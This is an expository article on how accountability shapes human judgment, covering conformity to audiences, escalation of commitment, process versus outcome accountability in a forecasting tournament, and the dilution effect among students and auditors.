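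A judge can also conform without any hint about the case. If the evaluator is known to lean in one direction by an amount b, then m = θ + b + u, and the best report becomes

r = s + b

An evaluator who habitually underestimates project costs by 2 million has b = −2, so a judge whose reading is 4 reports 2. The return on careful work is still 1, because a better reading helps the judge guess what the evaluator believes. The judge therefore investigates as thoroughly as before, but adjusts the answer to match the evaluator's expected belief.

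An audience's views are unknown only if people cannot tell even which way it leans. If a company hid what a reviewer thought of each employee but everyone knew he was strict, managers would still lower their ratings.

The model explains agreement with an audience better than it explains self-criticism. In the model, a judge with no hint of the audience's view has the most to gain from reading carefully but never has to imagine an objection. It also assumes that the judge cares only about the penalty, whereas many employees would be ashamed to submit a number they did not believe.

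### Whether organisations can prevent it

In Prendergast's model, the boss should hide her opinion for as long as possible. An Overcoming Bias post objects that bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear, and suggests that they do so to show dominance or because they have bosses of their own. A senior manager who cannot judge the work directly may think less of a boss whose subordinates disagree with her. The boss then benefits from telling her subordinates what she thinks, as long as she still appears to welcome dissent. The post offers this as speculation, and one reader replied that disagreeing with management was more fashionable in the places he had worked.

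Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute Prendergast's claim that firms must trade off employees' effort against their honesty. They show that under an optimal contract, which they call an integrity contract, the employee both works hard and reports truthfully. On this view, conformity comes from badly designed rewards. But a person who has to justify a decision to a colleague or a committee usually has no contract covering that conversation.

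Advisers may also tell people what they are ready to hear even when nobody rewards them for agreeing. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) model an adviser who knows more about several projects than the person choosing between them. Both want the best project chosen, but the adviser ignores what the other person would gain by rejecting them all. An architect might know that an unusual design would suit a client best, but expect the client to doubt the recommendation and build nothing. The architect then recommends a more conventional design, even though both would have been happier with the unusual one.

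Che and colleagues find this pandering when rejecting every project is a moderately attractive option. The favoured project is the one that looks better once the adviser has recommended it, which need not be the one with the higher expected value at the start. Some pandering remains even under the best rules the decision maker could set without payments, so Ewerhart and Schmitz's proposed solution may depend on being able to pay people for honesty.

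Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that markets already deal with the problem because firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt. He places the real problem in government, which has no such feedback. Competition may well remove the worst cases, but in Prendergast's setting nobody learns the true number, so the cost of conformity is hard to trace. A firm can also keep a costly habit for years if its competitors share it.

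### Advertising professionals

In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) studied employees in the account, research and creative departments of several advertising agencies. Their audiences differed even within the same agency. According to Brown, supervisors of account and research staff tend to favour quantitative analysis, whereas creative departments value empathy and personal judgment.

The experiment simulated an agency meeting about advertisements. Participants first judged 12 advertisements privately. They then received research data and predicted numerically how much consumers would like each one. Brown varied how informative the research was and how strongly participants expected to answer for their predictions. Brown then used regression to estimate how much weight each person gave to the research and to their own judgment.

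Accountable research and account staff gave the research more weight than unaccountable colleagues in the same departments did, while accountable creative staff gave it less. Each group relied more on the kind of reasoning its own department respected, a pattern Brown calls policy bolstering. Accountability may therefore make it harder for the two groups to agree on an advertisement.

These participants adopted their audience's method, whereas those in the 1989 experiment adopted their audience's opinions. A creative director may not know whether her department will like an advertisement but still know that her colleagues will respect an appeal to instinct more than survey results. An audience can therefore influence how people argue about a case even when they don't know its opinion of the case.

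Ordinary defensiveness does not explain the results well. All the participants had made private judgments before they saw the research, so if accountability had simply made them defend those judgments, research and account staff should also have given the research less weight. It is harder to rule out that accountable people fall back on the method they know best, whoever the audience is, because Brown could not assign people to departments at random.

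Accountability also had a useful effect. When the research was a poor guide to consumers' reactions, accountable participants relied more on their own judgment, so they were paying attention to the quality of the data. But they became more confident in their predictions whether or not they were accurate. Tetlock and Kim had found instead that accountability brought students' confidence closer to their accuracy. One possible reason is that the professionals had a method they expected their colleagues to accept, while the students did not know what would satisfy their audience.

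### Negotiators and the people they represent

A union negotiator who has to present a deal to her members usually knows that they want her to give up as little as possible. According to Tetlock and colleagues' account of the research, such negotiators refuse concessions and use competitive tactics because they want to look strong. This protects their reputation with their own side but makes the conflict harder to settle.

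De Dreu (2014), in *Negotiating Deals*, warns that pressure from constituents may prevent negotiators from reaching deals that leave both parties better off. If a union cares most about holidays and the employer cares most about wages, the union could accept a smaller pay rise in return for more days off, and both would gain. But a union negotiator who has to tell her members that she gave way on pay may reject the trade, even though they would have preferred it to the deal she eventually brings back.

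Negotiators may also misjudge what their constituents want. In experiments that compared hawkish and dovish constituencies, representatives of both kinds were more competitive when they had to answer to their constituents. If accountability simply moved people towards their audience's views, answering to doves should have made representatives more conciliatory. Perhaps they assumed that any group wants its representative to win, or they worried more about looking weak than about following instructions.

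### Audiences that disagree with each other

Conforming is harder when a person answers to two audiences with opposite views. The manager's reviewer may want strict ratings, while her team, which will also see the ratings, expects generous ones. People under such cross-pressures may turn to the low-effort ways of avoiding a decision that Green, Visser and Tetlock studied, such as postponing it or passing it to someone else.

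A small extension of the illustration shows when escape becomes attractive. Suppose that the judge knows the beliefs of both evaluators, m₁ and m₂, and pays a penalty to each. The best report is halfway between them, which leaves a total penalty of

(m₁ − m₂)² / 2

If one evaluator believes the cost is 4 and the other believes it is 8, the judge reports 6 and incurs a penalty of 8. If they believe it is 2 and 10, the judge still reports 6 but the penalty is 32. Doubling the disagreement quadruples the penalty, while the penalty for handing the estimate to a colleague may not change. People should therefore be most tempted to avoid decisions on which their audiences disagree most, and these are often the decisions that most need careful thought.

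The halfway answer also requires no thought, because the judge can find it without investigating the project. A good compromise on a policy question often changes the terms of the dispute. For example, a participant in the 1989 experiment proposed a narrow rule on executions that gives each side something it cares about. Finding a rule like that takes work, and the person who proposes it may get no thanks from either audience.

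### Judges and central bankers

Elected judges answer to an audience whose preferences they can often guess. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, examined 22,095 criminal cases from the 1990s in Pennsylvania, where trial judges face a yes-or-no retention vote every ten years. They argued that voters know little about most sentences and notice leniency more readily than excessive punishment, so a judge who wants to stay in office has reason to be harsher when a vote is near.

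Judges gave longer sentences as their next election approached. Huber and Gordon attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of prison time to this effect. The timing suggests a temporary shift, because a lasting change of opinion about punishment would not follow the electoral calendar. It does not show whether the judges were aware of the shift, since a judge who reads more angry letters before an election may sincerely find the next robbery more serious.

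In 1993, members of the Federal Reserve committee that sets United States interest rates learned that transcripts of their past meetings existed, and the bank agreed to publish transcripts after five years. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members then became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. They had already known what he wanted, but now a wider audience would eventually be able to read their objections, including any that turned out to be mistaken.

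Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, analysed the language of the same meetings and found a benefit as well. They compared experienced members with less experienced ones, who had more reason to worry about their reputations. After the change, the less experienced members seemed better prepared but also showed signs of greater conformity. A measure of influence within the committee suggested that the gain from preparation was larger than the loss from conformity. The two studies are compatible, since a member can arrive with more evidence and still be less willing to contradict the chairman.

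### When agreeing with an audience is legitimate

People are sometimes supposed to follow the views of those they answer to. Tetlock points out in his interview with Government Executive that in most organisations people at the bottom answer to those at the top, and that democracy ultimately reverses this. A mayor who moves money from roads to parks because residents prefer parks is doing what they elected her to do, even if she has not thought about the budget in a more complex way.

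How much weight an audience's views deserve depends partly on the question. Residents are the best authority on what they want from their town, but they know much less than a trial judge about whether a particular defendant is guilty. Sentencing falls in between, because a state that elects its judges may want the community's view of punishment to count. Even so, it is hard to defend giving two people different sentences for the same crime because one came to court closer to an election.

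Agreeing with the audience can also make a judgment more accurate when the audience knows more than the judge. If the evaluator's error variance in the illustration is 1/4 and the judge's is still 1, a judge with an exact hint can copy the evaluator and cut the report's error variance from 1 to 1/4, which helps anyone who reads only the report. The evaluator still learns nothing, so an organisation that already has an expert gains little from asking a second person who knows the expert's opinion.

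The case for following an audience's views is weaker if the person accountable to that audience has shaped those views. Tetlock told Government Executive that people at the top have far more resources for manipulating the views of people at the bottom than people at the bottom have for resisting. For example, a leader can spend a year persuading voters that a policy is necessary and then adopt it because they demand it.

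People may also disagree about which responses to an audience count as failings. In *Cognitive Biases and Organizational Correctives*, Tetlock asked managers to evaluate supposed biases in individual judgment and different ways of coping with accountability between supervisors and employees. In the subtitle, he asks whether both "disease and cure" depend on the politics of the person judging them. A manager who values loyalty might see a subordinate's agreement as good teamwork, while another would want to know what the subordinate thought before the boss spoke.

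## Why it matters when accountability begins and what is judged

Head office might tell the manager about her review before she opens the two employees' files, after she has read them but before she fills in the forms, or after she has submitted the ratings. Her accountability is pre-decisional in the first two cases, but in experiments people have benefited much more from learning of it before they see the evidence than after.

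### Learning of accountability before or after the evidence

Tetlock's 1983 murder-trial study tested whether it matters when people learn they are accountable. Participants read evidence for and against a murder defendant, in varying order, and judged whether he was guilty. Without accountability, they gave too much weight to whatever they had read first, which psychologists call a primacy effect. According to Psych Safety, accountability made people rely less on their early theory of the case when interpreting the evidence, but only if they knew they were accountable before they saw it. First impressions still influenced participants who learned this after seeing the evidence but before giving a verdict.

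In Tetlock and Kim's experiment on predicting questionnaire answers, telling people they would have to justify their judgments also helped only when they were told early. Telling them later can therefore be too late to help, even if they are still free to choose any answer.

The likely reason is that people interpret evidence as they read it. If a witness saw the defendant near the victim's house, a reader who already suspects him may take this as a sign of guilt, while a reader who doubts the charge may think he was walking home. Suppose a reader sees two items of evidence for guilt and then two equally strong items for innocence. She counts each item as one point, or as half a point if it goes against her current leaning, because she explains part of it away. She reaches two points for guilt, and the evidence for innocence lowers that only to one. In the opposite order, the same items would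 have left her with one point for innocence. If she then learns that she must justify her verdict, thinking hard about her total won't correct it, because she no longer remembers what she discounted.

This example is only an illustration, but it suggests an experiment. Researchers could let some of the people who learn late that they will be held accountable read the evidence again. A second reading should help if they misread or skimmed it the first time. But if they have privately settled on a verdict and are already defending it, rereading may only give them more arguments for it.

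First impressions do not always determine the final judgment, however. *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022) describes a mock trial in which jurors stated halfway through which way they were leaning, after being told that this was not binding. Jurors who had seen only incriminating evidence by then leaned strongly towards conviction, but after they had read the evidence in the defendant's favour, 32% convicted him, compared with 40% of jurors who read the two kinds of evidence in a balanced order. The later evidence had more influence, so a warning at the start would have had no primacy effect to remove.

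The instructions may have mattered too. These jurors had recorded a leaning, but they were allowed to abandon it and nobody would ask them to defend it. In the 1989 experiment, by contrast, participants who marked their attitudes and still expected a conversation wrote simpler and more one-sided thoughts. A manager who wants early opinions from her staff might therefore tell them that those opinions are provisional, and wait to question them until everyone has seen all the evidence.

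### Defending a decision that has gone badly

Suppose the manager gave her friend the higher rating, he was promoted because of it, and he is now doing the new job poorly. Head office asks her to explain. She could say that she misjudged him, or that he needs more time and a larger budget. If she chooses the second answer, the company will spend more money on her mistake.

Psych Safety reports that Tetlock called the search for ways to justify past conduct "retrospective rationality". It is a form of defensive bolstering, and he linked it to the organisational psychologist Barry Staw's experiments on escalating commitment, the tendency to put more resources into a course of action because of what has already been invested in it. In Staw's 1976 paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, people put more new money into a failed investment if they had chosen it themselves than if somebody else had.

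Fox and Staw (1979) tested when this tendency is strongest by putting decision makers in the role of an administrator whose policy was failing. They varied how secure the administrator's job was and how sceptical the board was of the policy. Those with insecure jobs and a sceptical board committed themselves most strongly to the failing policy, responding to the board's doubts by investing more rather than by becoming more careful.

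Rationalisation is one explanation for the escalation. An administrator who has to persuade a hostile board collects arguments for the policy and may come to believe them. But he could also escalate while seeing the situation clearly. Suppose another $10 million would give the policy a one-in-five chance of bringing in $20 million. The organisation should refuse, since it would pay $10 million for an expected return of $4 million. But if the administrator expects to lose his job unless the policy recovers, spending the money gives him a one-in-five chance of staying, while stopping gives him none. A colleague whose job is secure doesn't have this incentive to take the risk.

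Fox and Staw's result fits both explanations, which call for different remedies. An administrator who has convinced himself that the policy will work needs someone else to assess the evidence, while one who is gambling on a policy he doubts needs to be able to admit failure without losing his job. An experimenter could tell the two apart by asking for a confidential estimate of the policy's chances and paying for accuracy. The gambler would give a low estimate but continue to spend.

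The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a database of repeated studies, lists two attempts to repeat Staw's original experiment, one with mixed results and one that failed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support. People sometimes put more money into their own failures, but the effect of personal responsibility is less reliable than its place in management teaching suggests.

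### Attempts to reduce escalation

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways to make decision makers more responsive to evidence that a project is failing. Three worked best: making a bad outcome less threatening, setting a minimum target in advance and changing policy if the project missed it, and evaluating people on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out. Reducing the threat should work best on an administrator who is gambling to keep his job. Setting a target should work on one who is rationalising, because he set the standard before he had a failure to excuse.

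Targets worked less well with experienced managers. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* reports experiments in which senior executives strongly tended to continue with failing new products. Committing to their own stopping rule at launch did not greatly reduce this tendency. Neither did better information about market uncertainty and other uses for the money, because the executives distorted the information to make the product look more successful than it was. Someone who distorts information in this way can still present an orderly decision process, with a forecast, a budget and a list of risks.

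Simonson and Staw's finding that process accountability reduced escalation, while outcome accountability tended to increase it, has become one of the main arguments for process accountability. In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) tried to extend this result but could not reproduce it. Their first experiment kept the materials and procedure as close to the original as possible and found no effect of either kind of accountability. They then used a larger sample and put more pressure on participants to justify themselves, but again found no effect.

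Until someone reproduces Simonson and Staw's result, it is weak support for the claim that judging people on process keeps them from escalating. Process accountability might work by making people search for information more evenly, which takes time to affect their decisions. That could explain why a short experiment finds no effect, but not why Simonson and Staw found one with much the same procedure.

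Some of the same researchers had similar trouble with loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. In 2009 Vieider reported that accountability reduced it. Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse*, tested whether process or outcome accountability was responsible. Neither had any effect in two experiments, so they then tried to replicate Vieider's study directly.

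### When each kind of accountability works better

Outcomes depend partly on luck, which is still a good argument for judging people on process. If an analyst correctly estimates that a coup has a 20% chance of succeeding, she will look wrong the one time in five that it succeeds. Punishing her for those cases teaches her little about forecasting the next coup.

Outcome accountability also gives people no guidance. According to Chang and colleagues, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, who already wants a hit and may only become more nervous. Chang and colleagues cite Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's experiment, in which participants judged other people's attitudes, as evidence that outcome accountability reduces complex thinking. They also cite other experiments in which it made people less attentive or less motivated to understand a problem.

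Whether process accountability improves accuracy may depend on how the facts combine. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) ran three studies in which people judged cases from several cues. Process accountability consistently produced better judgments than outcome accountability when each cue contributed separately to the answer, as when a house is worth more for each extra room and for each mile closer to the city. The advantage did not extend to tasks in which one cue's effect depended on another, as when fertiliser helps a crop in a wet year but damages it in a dry one. Process accountability encouraged people to work out a separate rule for each cue, and such rules cannot describe how cues interact.

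People can also follow a good rule too closely or not closely enough. In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) gave participants a task in which the cues predicted the answer only some of the time. Process accountability led people to stick to the rules when they should have departed from them, while outcome accountability led them to break the rules when they shouldn't have.

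Which error is worse depends on how good the rule is. Suppose there are two possible answers and always following the rule gives the right one 70% of the time. Someone who tries to beat the rule by choosing the other answer in three cases out of ten, picked more or less at random, is right only 58% of the time. If conditions then change so that the rule is right only 40% of the time, someone who notices and always chooses the opposite answer is right 60% of the time, compared with 40% for someone who keeps following the rule. An organisation that judges only process will do well while the rule is good, but may be slow to find out that conditions have changed.

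Group norms can reduce either error. In two further studies, Patil and colleagues found that norms focused on oneself weakened the link between process accountability and excessive conformity, while norms focused on other people weakened the link between outcome accountability and excessive deviation.

### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Chang and colleagues thought that most of this research was limited because the tasks were stable and usually lasted a single session, and because the experimenters already knew the correct answers and good ways to reach them. They therefore compared the two kinds of accountability in a forecasting tournament that ran from August 2014 to June 2015, sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The main experiment had 1,850 participants, mostly men and nearly all with a university degree. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether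 North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015, and could revise each forecast until the question closed.

Everyone in the main experiment took a 90-minute forecasting course that taught them, among other things, to look up how often similar events had happened before and to review their past mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned people to be held accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts, for the quality of their forecasting process, or for both with equal weight. Some forecasters worked alone and others in teams.

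Half of the process score was based on behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating forecasts often, linking to sources and reading relevant news stories. The researchers told forecasters roughly how they calculated this half but did not list the behaviours. For the other half, about eleven raters read each written justification, without seeing the forecast or the writer's name, and judged how useful it was and how well it applied the training.

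The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities that a forecaster gives to the possible answers:

Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if that answer was correct and 0 if not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2. A forecaster who gives 75% to the correct answer of a two-answer question scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. The table shows the score of each group's average forecast.

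| What forecasters answered for | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 |
| Outcome and process | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

On questions with two possible answers, a forecaster who always gave the correct one a probability of about 63% would get roughly the outcome group's score, and one who always gave it about 59% would get roughly the process group's. The difference between individual forecasters in the two groups was even smaller, at 0.018 points, and was statistically significant on only one of two measures of accuracy. Individuals in the two groups did about equally well on questions early in the season, but those in the outcome group did better on later ones. Outcome accountability may need many rounds of feedback before it helps, which a single-session experiment cannot provide.

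The gap was much larger in a separate comparison between outcome accountability (0.282) and no accountability (0.411). This is poor evidence that accountability itself improves forecasts because, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, they did not randomly assign people to the unaccountable group. That group also received no training and no feedback on its forecasts. Training made no significant difference among accountable forecasters, but people who never learn how their forecasts turned out will find it hard to improve.

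In all three groups of the main experiment, forecasters who reported using the course's guidelines more often were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest reason to use them, was the least accurate. Careful forecasters may simply be more likely to use guidelines, in which case rewarding others for using them will not make them as careful.

Process accountability did improve explanations. Readers who saw a justification from the process group changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. These changes improved accuracy 85% of the time, by a similar amount whichever group the writer came from. The process group therefore helped its readers more often, although its own forecasts were slightly worse. An agency whose analysts must inform other people might accept that tradeoff.

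The process group knew some of its audience's views. Its members could not know which forecast a rater favoured, but they had taken the course and knew what kind of reasoning would earn a high score. In this they resembled the advertising staff who relied on whatever method their department respected. Chang and colleagues place their version of process accountability between strict rules for each step of a job and the looser arrangement of most laboratory studies. The tournament does not show how forecasters would have done under the looser arrangement.

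### How process accountability becomes a ritual

Tetlock and Mellers discuss the effects of writing an organisation's idea of good reasoning into rules. A 2007 directive required United States intelligence analysts to describe the reliability of their sources, express uncertainty properly, separate evidence from assumptions and include alternative analysis where appropriate. It also called for accurate judgments, with the caveat that accuracy can be hard to establish.

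These instructions are sensible, but an analyst can follow most of them without thinking. She can add a paragraph on an alternative that nobody in her office takes seriously, then write "moderate confidence" beside a conclusion she reached before reading the evidence. Tetlock and Mellers warn that process accountability can become a bureaucratic ritual, in which colleagues approve one another's work and the paperwork serves mainly to deflect awkward questions from outsiders. Analysts may also put effort into convincing superiors of their rigour that could have gone into understanding the world.

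Reviewers who share an analyst's outlook may miss the same errors she does, and a dogmatic superior may intimidate those who notice them. If an analyst disagrees with everyone else, her colleagues may call her methods deficient. A record of outcomes gives her some protection, because it will eventually show whether she was right.

Specific rules might make decisions more impartial, while general standards leave people to work out what a good decision requires. Experiments comparing the two found only tentative evidence that general standards increase effort, and no clear evidence that specific rules improve impartiality.

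Judging people on outcomes also invites manipulation. Tetlock and Mellers cite managers at the food company Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying early for services, at a cost to the company. Analysts could raise their accuracy scores by forecasting more events that are easy to predict, or by describing a wrong forecast as right except for its timing. They might also keep useful information from colleagues they are competing with.

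Some forecasts are hard to score even when everyone is honest. If a government acts on a warning and prevents the disaster, the warning will look mistaken. Tetlock and Mellers also ask how to judge an expert who thought in 1988 that the Soviet Union would break up within ten years but not within five. It broke up in 1991, so the expert was wrong to rule out a breakup within five years but was much closer to the truth than most specialists.

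A mixture of the two kinds of accountability seems most reasonable for this kind of work. In the tournament, the hybrid group's average forecast was nearly as accurate as the outcome group's, and its explanations were nearly as persuasive as the process group's. Tetlock and Mellers suggest the weights could vary with the task. Process deserves more weight where good methods reliably produce good results, and outcomes deserve more where conditions change and the organisation can score many similar decisions.

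### Judges who must write reasons

Courts in many countries require judges to explain their decisions in writing, which is a form of process accountability. A judge knows of the requirement before she hears any evidence, which is the best time to learn of it. But she may write most of her opinion after she has made up her mind, when defensive bolstering is more likely. She also knows what kinds of reasons an appeal court accepts. The requirement could therefore make her examine a case more carefully, or lead her to find acceptable reasons for what she had already decided.

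Experienced legal decision makers can still be biased. In experiments with summaries of real cases, the order of the evidence influenced judges, prosecutors and attorneys, as it did lay people. All these groups also judged a piece of evidence more extremely if they had just rated an opposing piece than if they had only read it. Although these professionals are used to giving reasons, the results do not show how a judge decides when she has to write reasons for the case in front of her.

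To test whether writing reasons reduces bias or only justifies it, researchers could give judges two versions of a contract dispute that differ only in a legally irrelevant detail, such as whether the defendant is polite or rude, and ask half of the judges for written reasons. Suppose that, among judges who write nothing, 60% rule against the rude defendant and 40% rule against the polite one. If 50% of the judges who write reasons rule against each defendant, writing has removed the bias. If the figures are still 60% and 40%, and the opinions discuss only the contract, the judges have given respectable grounds for biased decisions.

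In the second case, a judge who dislikes the defendant may sincerely find his account of a disputed phone call less convincing, and another judge could reasonably agree with her. Each opinion might be legally sound, and the bias would appear only if someone compared many opinions, but an appeal court usually reads them one at a time.

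## When having to justify makes judgment worse

An appeal court might fairly ask a judge whether she considered everything in the case file. If much of the file is irrelevant, preparing for that question could make her verdict worse, because she may use facts she should have ignored.

A simple form of this error is the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts weaken the predictions people make from relevant ones. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley demonstrated it in 1981. In studies of this kind, people who knew only how many hours a week a student studied made more extreme predictions about his grades than people who also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants he kept.

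### Predicting a student's grades

Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*, tested whether accountability reduces or increases this error. They asked 160 students to predict the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants learned nothing else about him. Others also read irrelevant facts, such as that he played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. The rest received additional relevant evidence, which either supported the first fact (he studied 31 hours and found his courses extremely interesting) or conflicted with it (he studied 31 hours but found them boring).

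Half of the participants learned, before reading anything, that researchers would interview them on tape about the information people use to form impressions of others. The other half heard that not even the experimenter would know their answers. The two study times, four kinds of information and two accountability conditions made 16 groups of ten.

The researchers treated a fact as irrelevant only if at least 80% of a separate group of students had judged it useless for predicting grades. They also told participants that the information might not be useful to them, and that anyone with nothing useful to go on should predict the university's average, about 3.0. The distance between a prediction and 3.0 therefore shows how much weight the participant gave the evidence.

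In a second task with the same design, participants used an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6 to judge how likely it was that a psychotherapy patient called David was a child abuser. The table gives the average distance from 3.0 for Robert and from 6 for David.

| Information | Robert, accountable | Robert, unaccountable | David, accountable | David, unaccountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts only | 0.62 | 0.58 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
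| Irrelevant facts added | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| Supporting evidence added | 0.78 | 0.67 | 3.65 | 2.65 |
| Conflicting evidence added | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Irrelevant facts weakened accountable participants' predictions far more than those of unaccountable participants. Unaccountable participants' predictions kept about 55% of their original distance for Robert and 62% for David, compared with about 18% for both among accountable participants. Accountable participants also made nearly the same prediction about Robert whether the added facts were useless (0.11) or gave them a real reason for doubt (0.08). They considered more of the information but were no better at telling which of it mattered.

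### Why caution does not explain the result

When accountable participants knew only Robert's study hours, their predictions were as bold as those of unaccountable participants, and when they had supporting evidence, their predictions were bolder. The difference was clearest for David, where supporting evidence took accountable participants a full point further from the midpoint than unaccountable ones. These results are evidence against the idea that people who expect questions simply avoid saying anything bold, which would have made accountable participants' predictions milder whatever they had read.

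Their written thoughts suggest that accountable participants went wrong by reading meaning into irrelevant facts. One took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another decided that a cheerful person was probably superficial, and a third thought that someone who plays sports now and then must have the energy to do well. When given irrelevant facts, accountable participants scored 2.10 for integrative complexity and unaccountable ones 1.50. When given only the study hours, they scored 1.35 and 1.40, because they had little information to interpret.

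However, complex thinking explains only part of the dilution. Among participants who read irrelevant facts, the correlation between accountability and bold predictions about Robert weakened from −0.36 to −0.21 when the researchers adjusted for complexity. Strained inferences also weaken a prediction only if they point the other way. For example, deciding that Robert is energetic makes a low prediction milder but a high one bolder.

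The usual explanation for dilution is that people predict by resemblance. Someone who studies 3 hours a week closely resembles the common picture of a failing student. Tennis and cheerfulness are not part of that picture, so adding them makes Robert resemble it less, and failure seems less likely. Being bored by his courses does fit, which is why supporting evidence makes the prediction bolder.

A statistician would treat the added facts differently. Suppose that the best prediction from study hours and plants is

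grade = 3.0 + b × (hours − average hours) + c × (plants − average plants)

If plants have nothing to do with grades or study habits, then c = 0, and learning that Robert has twelve plants does not change the prediction.

This makes dilution an error of reasoning, but the milder predictions were not necessarily less accurate. Robert was fictional, so he had no real grades to compare them with. If students overestimate how much study hours reveal about grades, a prediction close to 3.0 might even be more accurate for a real student. That would be luck, since knowing that a student plays tennis does not make study hours less informative.

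### Whether dilution is reasonable in conversation

If a colleague asks you to guess Robert's grades and mentions that he plays tennis, you will probably assume that the tennis matters. The philosopher Paul Grice described it as a norm of conversation that people say things relevant to its purpose. Tetlock and Boettger raise this as an objection to their own interpretation. It was sensible for participants to assume that the experimenters had chosen the facts for a reason, and those who expected to discuss their impressions with the researchers had more reason to assume it. The interview was to be about how participants used the information, which may have added to the pressure to use it, because anyone who had ignored nine tenths of it would have had little to say.

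Later researchers disagreed about how much of the dilution effect this explains. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, found no dilution when they gave participants reason to doubt that the usual conversational norms applied. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data and found weak support at best for their explanation. Igou defended it in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007), and Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Is Diagnostic Evidence on the Dilution Effect Weakened*, rejected most of the defence.

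Meyvis and Janiszewski (2002), in *Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits*, found that irrelevant product information weakened people's belief that a product would deliver a benefit, even after they had acknowledged that the information was irrelevant. This result is harder to reconcile with the conversational explanation, because people who have just called a fact irrelevant are not assuming that the speaker had a good reason to mention it.

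Conversational norms could still explain why accountability made dilution worse, even if they don't explain dilution in general. An experimenter could test this by telling participants that a computer had picked the extra facts at random. The extra dilution among accountable people should disappear if courtesy to the researcher leads them to assume the facts are relevant, but remain if they are looking for anything they might have to answer for.

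How safe it is to assume that facts are relevant also depends on who supplies them. A friend describing Robert has no reason to mislead anyone. Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017), in *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, point out that a company hiding a fraud does have a reason, and will probably show its auditors plenty of favourable information. They argue that conversational norms fit auditing poorly, because auditors sort relevant evidence from irrelevant every day.

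### Studies of auditors

Hackenbrack found in 1992 that dilution also affects auditors, whose judgments of fraud risk became less extreme when they received irrelevant information. Two studies published in 1997 tested whether accountability makes this worse, as it had for students. Perry (2015) describes both studies in *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments*.

Hoffman and Patton asked auditors to estimate the likelihood of fraud in six cases. They told some that their answers would stay anonymous, and others that they might have to defend them before a panel of experienced auditors. Irrelevant facts lowered both groups' estimates, and accountability did not increase this dilution. Accountable auditors gave higher estimates of fraud overall. They may have guessed that the panel would forgive a false alarm more easily than a missed fraud. If so, they knew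 something about their audience's views.

Glover had auditors judge the risk of errors in a company's accounts receivable, the money its customers owe it. They read eight short cases, then a long one that repeated the relevant facts of a short case and added irrelevant ones. The irrelevant facts diluted their judgments, and accountability again made no significant difference. Time pressure reduced the dilution, apparently because it made auditors concentrate on the facts that mattered most.

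Favere-Marchesi and Pincus (2006), in *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence*, reached a different conclusion with internal auditors. Accountability affected how often they diluted their judgments and by how much, although the level of the organisation they reported to had no significant effect. Studies of auditors therefore disagree, and the large effect among students can't be assumed to be typical of professionals. One possible reason is that auditors expect superiors to review their files, and may keep expecting it even when an experiment promises anonymity.

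Experience seems to help more than accountability does. In a 1999 study by Shelton, irrelevant facts diluted auditors' judgments about whether a company could stay in business if the auditors were seniors (a fairly junior rank), but had no significant effect on the judgments of managers and partners.

Checklists, which firms often give to less experienced staff, may make judgment worse. Wood, in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, gave a fraud case to 140 senior auditors, some of whom also had a list of warning signs. Those with the list lowered their estimates of fraud more in response to irrelevant facts. Wood's explanation is that the list encourages auditors to compare the client with a typical fraudulent company. Any fact that isn't on the list, such as which holidays the client gives its staff, then looks like a sign of honesty. An organisation that wants its staff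 to follow a careful process could easily introduce the same kind of list.

### Choosing what is easiest to defend

Having to justify a choice may also lead a person to pick the option she can give the best reasons for, even if she would have been happier with another.

Suppose the manager is buying laptops for her team and slightly prefers an $800 model to a $1,200 one. The supplier then offers a third model at $1,600, which she does not want. The $1,200 laptop is now in the middle, and she can tell head office that she avoided both the cheapest and the most expensive. But her team's needs haven't changed, so the third model should not affect her choice between the other two unless she learns something new about them from it. A supplier who understands the appeal of the middle option can sell more of the $1,200 model by also advertising the $1,600 one, even if hardly anybody buys it.

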